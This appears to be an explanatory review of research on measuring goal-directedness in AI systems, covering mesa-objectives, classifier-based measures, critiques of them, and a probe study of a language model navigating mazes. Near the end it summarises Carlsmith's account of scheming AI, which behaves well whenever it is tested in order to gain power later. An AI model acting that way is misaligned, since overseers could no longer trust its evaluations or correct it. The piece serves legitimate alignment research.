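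A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it doesn't search for a way to do so. Its designer did that, by considering possible caps and choosing one that would work. Hubinger and colleagues therefore distinguish a system's purpose, which is what someone or something has optimised it to do, from its goal, which is what the system itself optimises for. In these terms a simple homing torpedo has a purpose but no goal, although it was the standard example of an intrinsically purposeful machine in 1943. Ashby's homeostat comes closer to having a goal, since it searches through its own settings. But it has to try each one in the world, whereas a planner can compare options before acting.

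The definition matters for machine learning because nobody writes a neural network's behaviour line by line. Instead, a training program repeatedly adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights, until its outputs score well on an objective that people have chosen. The training program is an optimiser, and the network it produces may be one too, with its own objective, which Hubinger and colleagues call the mesa-objective. They distinguish this from the behavioural objective, which an observer would infer from perfect knowledge of what the system does. Anything has a behavioural objective, even a brick, because an observer can always say that it aims to do exactly what it does.

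This approach excludes the marble, the bottle cap and Block's table, since none of them searches for anything that scores well on an objective. It may exclude too much, because an animal could find food reliably by habit, without comparing plans, and many people would still say it had the goal of eating. Hubinger and colleagues admit in a footnote that they do not know whether search is necessary or sufficient for a system to have a coherent objective. Their definition is also hard to apply, because nothing in a network's weights is labelled as a search or an objective.

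Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, used a simpler kind of internal evidence. They considered generating policies either by choosing actions at random or by choosing a reward at random and finding a policy that earns nearly as much of it as possible. A policy counts as goal-directed if it is more likely to have come from the second process. A classifier, a program that sorts examples into classes, can estimate this likelihood after training on equal numbers of policies from each process. If it gives a policy an 80 per cent chance of having come from the second process, the policy's score is 0.8/0.2, or 4. A variant compares ordinary rewards with sparse ones, which a system can earn in only a few states and so must plan further ahead to reach.

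Xu and Rivera looked for a counterpart to sparse reward in the training signal of a language model. They further trained copies of Meta's Llama-2-7B on mathematical word problems. Some copies learned from only one randomly chosen token (a word or piece of a word) in each text, and others learned from every token. Xu and Rivera then trained a classifier on the models' activations, the numbers a network computes while processing an input. On models trained with a second set of problems, the classifier correctly rated those that had learned from one token as the most sparsely trained. It placed models that had learned from ten tokens between these and the models that had learned from every token.

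The classifier had evidently found something that carried over from one set of problems to another, but there is little reason to think it was a goal. Its labels recorded how much of each text a model had learned from. Learning from fewer tokens might change a model less, and the classifier might have detected the size of the change. Xu and Rivera also based their definition of goals on Dennett's stance and called it agnostic about an agent's internal structure, so they were looking inside the model for signs of a property they had defined by behaviour.

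### The empty grid and the black hole

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue that neither behavioural nor internal tests can measure goals objectively. Several of their counterexamples concern MacDermott's mouse and can be checked against the formula.

In one example, the grid contains no cheese. Every move then has the same utility, so the model mouse moves at random whatever the value of β. It predicts the real mouse no better than a guess does, so the formula gives the real mouse a score of zero. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude instead that the measure, unless qualified, makes any agent goal-directed towards anything outside its influence, because wandering at random is as good as any other way of looking for cheese that isn't there.

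Rajcic and Søgaard concede in a footnote that the score is zero, but reply that zero is also the highest score available, so all behaviours are equally goal-directed towards the cheese. The behaviours do tie for the highest score, but a tie at zero does not show that the measure finds goals where there are none.

The empty grid reveals the opposite fault, because a mouse that sniffs at every square also scores zero, although most people would say it was looking for cheese. Dennett's observer could predict its movements by assuming it falsely believes the grid contains cheese. The formula calculates utility from what the grid really contains, so it cannot account for false beliefs and loses one of the main advantages of Dennett's approach. An experimenter could add cheese, but the score would then describe the mouse's behaviour in a different grid.

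In another counterexample, a black hole replaces the cheese and swallows the mouse whichever way it runs. Rajcic and Søgaard say that whether this mouse counts as goal-directed depends on how one formalises the situation. They are referring to a theorem in *Measuring Goal-Directedness* that a system always scores zero for a goal it cannot affect. The theorem applies if the causal diagram has no path from the mouse's move to the outcome. Someone might draw such a path because the mouse does move into the hole, but the formula would still give zero because both moves lead to the same utility. The score could rise above zero only if the investigator chose a different goal, such as reaching the hole quickly when one way is shorter.

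Both counterexamples fail as objections to the formula, but Rajcic and Søgaard raise a stronger objection. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want that piece of cheese, any cheese, the protein in it, or an end to its hunger. It may want to eat now, or only to keep the cheese from another mouse. Rosenblueth and Wiener faced the same problem of multiple goals with the torpedo, and MEG does not remove it, because someone has to supply the candidate goals.

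Rajcic and Søgaard argue against internal tests on the grounds that different mechanisms can pursue the same goal, so a classifier trained on one mechanism may miss another. They add that a goal may lie partly outside the system. A mouse that registers only that something is yellow can still be searching for cheese, if the yellow things around it are cheese. They also cite El-Gaby and colleagues, who found brain activity in mice that tracked the animal's progress through a task, and they take this to show that an animal can reach a goal without representing it.

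In their own experiment, they trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two sorting tasks, and then trained a classifier to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance, and they concluded that goals are not directly encoded in a network. The result supports only the narrower conclusion that this kind of classifier could not read the task from raw weights. Someone could probably have identified a network's task by giving it examples from each and seeing which it sorted correctly, or by examining its activations while it sorted them. It is also doubtful whether sorting points into two groups is a goal in the sense that matters for a mouse.

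Dennett considered the suggestion that belief is "in the eye of the beholder". *The intentional stance*, a university course page on his work, explains that he imagined Martians who could predict human behaviour from physics alone, without attributing beliefs to anyone. He replied that these Martians would miss something perfectly objective, the patterns in human behaviour that one can describe only in terms of beliefs and desires. For example, they might calculate every movement of a woman who phones for a taxi and of another who books one on a website, without noticing that both are trying to get to the station.

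A similar reply applies to measurement. Rajcic and Søgaard are right that a score describes how well a system fits a model that someone has chosen, but that does not make the score a matter of opinion. A mountain's height depends on a decision to measure from sea level, yet surveyors who have made that decision can still get the height wrong. Similarly, two investigators who agree on the grid, the possible moves and the utility of cheese will both give the 80 per cent mouse 0.19. This reply does not establish that the mouse has a single goal regardless of what anyone chooses to measure. Rajcic and Søgaard themselves allow that several interpretations may be equally valid if each predicts well, so they are closer to Dennett than their title suggests.

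They recommend watching how AI systems behave in realistic simulations with other agents, instead of trying to detect the systems' goals. This would reveal some dangerous behaviour without anyone needing to define a goal. But an investigator would still have to choose which situations to simulate, and a simulation provides only another finite record of behaviour.

### A language model in a maze

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, February 2026) tests one system, OpenAI's language model GPT-OSS-20B, by both its behaviour and its internals. The model had to find its way through mazes. It received a text picture of the whole maze, reasoned in words, and chose one step at a time until it reached a goal square. The mazes ranged from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 squares and from open floors to dense walls, with ten mazes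 of each kind and ten attempts at each maze.

The researchers first compared each move with the best available one. The model made more mistakes in larger mazes and in those with more walls. Rotating or reflecting a maze, or swapping its start and goal, made no significant difference. This suggests the model was responding to the layout of the task rather than to an accidental feature of the picture, such as a goal that was usually on the right.

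Arghal and colleagues then added keys. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When they removed the door and left the key, which now had no use, the model still picked it up in 17 per cent of attempts, and 75 per cent of its suboptimal moves went towards the key. They suggest that the model had learned from its training text that keys usually bring progress in games. Someone who saw only the mazes with doors would have had no reason to suspect this.

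For the internal test, the researchers trained probes, which are small separate networks that predict a particular fact from a model's activations. They recorded the activations just before the model began to reason. A probe used these and the coordinates of a square to predict whether the square held the model's own position, the goal, a wall or open floor. The researchers could combine the predictions for every square into a map of how the model apparently represented the maze.

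The better kind of probe identified about 70 per cent of squares correctly. Its maps were blurred and marked several neighbouring squares as the goal, but its best guess was on average less than two steps from the goal's true position, even in the largest mazes. The researchers then worked out the best moves on each decoded map and compared them with the model's moves.

| Width of maze | Moves that were optimal in the real maze | Moves that were optimal on the decoded map | Mistakes that were optimal on the decoded map |
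|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 97.3% | 90.1% | 48.3% |
| 9 | 95.2% | 88.2% | 42.4% |
| 11 | 84.1% | 77.3% | 74.2% |
| 13 | 79.4% | 78.5% | 64.5% |
| 15 | 78.7% | 78.5% | 60.1% |

The last column covers cases where the two kinds of evidence differ. Judged by behaviour alone, a move away from the goal is evidence that the model is not trying to reach it. But if the decoded map puts the goal on the other side, the same move looks like a sensible attempt by a mistaken agent. On average, 58 per cent of the model's mistakes were optimal on its decoded map. Arghal and colleagues conclude that many failures came from a poor picture of the maze rather than a lack of goal-directedness. The internal test thus helps separate willingness from ability, a problem Everitt and colleagues had approached through behaviour.

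However, the model's moves fitted the real maze better than the decoded map at every size. If the map showed what the model believed, and the model acted on its beliefs, we would expect the map to fit better. The researchers attribute the result to having reduced a blurred map to single positions for the goal and the model. When they allowed several likely positions, the maps accounted for more moves than the real maze did. But this also gives each move more ways to count as optimal, so it only weakly supports their explanation. Alternatively, the model may have improved its picture of the maze while reasoning, since it still had access to the maze's text.

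Their figures for agreement between the map and the maze are harder to interpret. They describe agreement as the share of moves that were optimal on both, and report 81.7 per cent for mazes 11 squares wide. But only 77.3 per cent of moves in those mazes were optimal on the map, so the 81.7 per cent must measure something else, perhaps how often the two sets of best moves matched.

Arghal and colleagues also trained a decoder to read the model's next ten moves from its activations. The decoder got the next move right 41.5 per cent of the time using activations from before the model reasoned and 66.5 per cent using those from afterwards, compared with 25 per cent for a random guess. For sequences of five or more moves, it did better with the activations from before the reasoning, though it got only 7.3 per cent of five-move sequences entirely right. The probes' maps also became less accurate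 after the reasoning, with the share of correct squares falling from about 75 per cent to 60 per cent. The researchers interpret these results to mean that reasoning replaces a broad picture of the maze with a decision about the next step.

A probe can read a fact from a model's activations that the model may not use. In Rosenblueth and Wiener's terms, the probe adds an output to a closed box, and an investigator also needs to add an input to test whether the model uses the fact. Arghal and colleagues tried to do this by replacing some of the model's activations with those from a maze in which the goal or the model was elsewhere. This changed the model's moves only when they replaced activations in every layer at once, and only at the text of the maze or just before the answer. Changing a single layer at the points where the probes had read the map had no effect. They accept that they have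 not shown that the decoded maps cause the model's behaviour.

Even a perfect map would not identify the goal, since a model trying to avoid the goal square could use the same map. The decoded plans are better evidence because they concern the model's upcoming actions, but a plan can serve more than one goal. The probes also had no category for keys, so they could not show whether the model treated a useless key as something to reach.

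### Red doors

Hubinger and colleagues use an imaginary maze to explain why a system's internal objective matters. Engineers train an agent in mazes where every door is red, and reward it for reaching a door. The agent may learn to pursue doors, or it may learn to pursue red things. An agent with either goal would earn full marks in training, and no one could tell which goal it had from its behaviour in those mazes. In a maze with blue doors and a few red objects, an agent that pursues doors would go to a door, and one that pursues red things would go to a red object. The second agent would be as skilful as before but would pursue the wrong thing, which can be worse than simply failing.

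An observer can tell these two agents apart by painting a door blue, but must first suspect that colour matters. AI developers face this problem on a larger scale, because people use a system in far more situations than anyone can test. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that their score describes a system only in the conditions where they measured it, and suggest that internal methods might eventually identify goals that also hold in new conditions.

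Testing becomes harder still if a system can tell when it is being tested. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, considered systems that perform well in training in order to gain power later. Such a system would behave well in any test of its motives, because passing would serve its aims. It resembles the counter that reports correctly for its first 100 inputs and then changes, except that it would change when it recognised an opportunity. Carlsmith personally estimated the chance of this outcome at about 25 per cent for a system that was somewhat more capable than humans, had coherent goals, understood its own situation and had gone through the standard training of the time. He added that such a system would be especially hard to detect from behaviour alone, without other evidence such as that from tools for understanding a model's internal processing.

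Testing internals does not by itself solve the problem of the red doors. A probe trained on activations from the original mazes cannot learn to distinguish "door" from "red", because every door in those mazes is red and nothing else is. To train a probe that could, the engineers would have to show the agent pictures of blue doors and of red objects that are not doors. They could then check which of the two the agent's plans depended on before letting it act, which would be an advantage if a single mistake could do serious harm.
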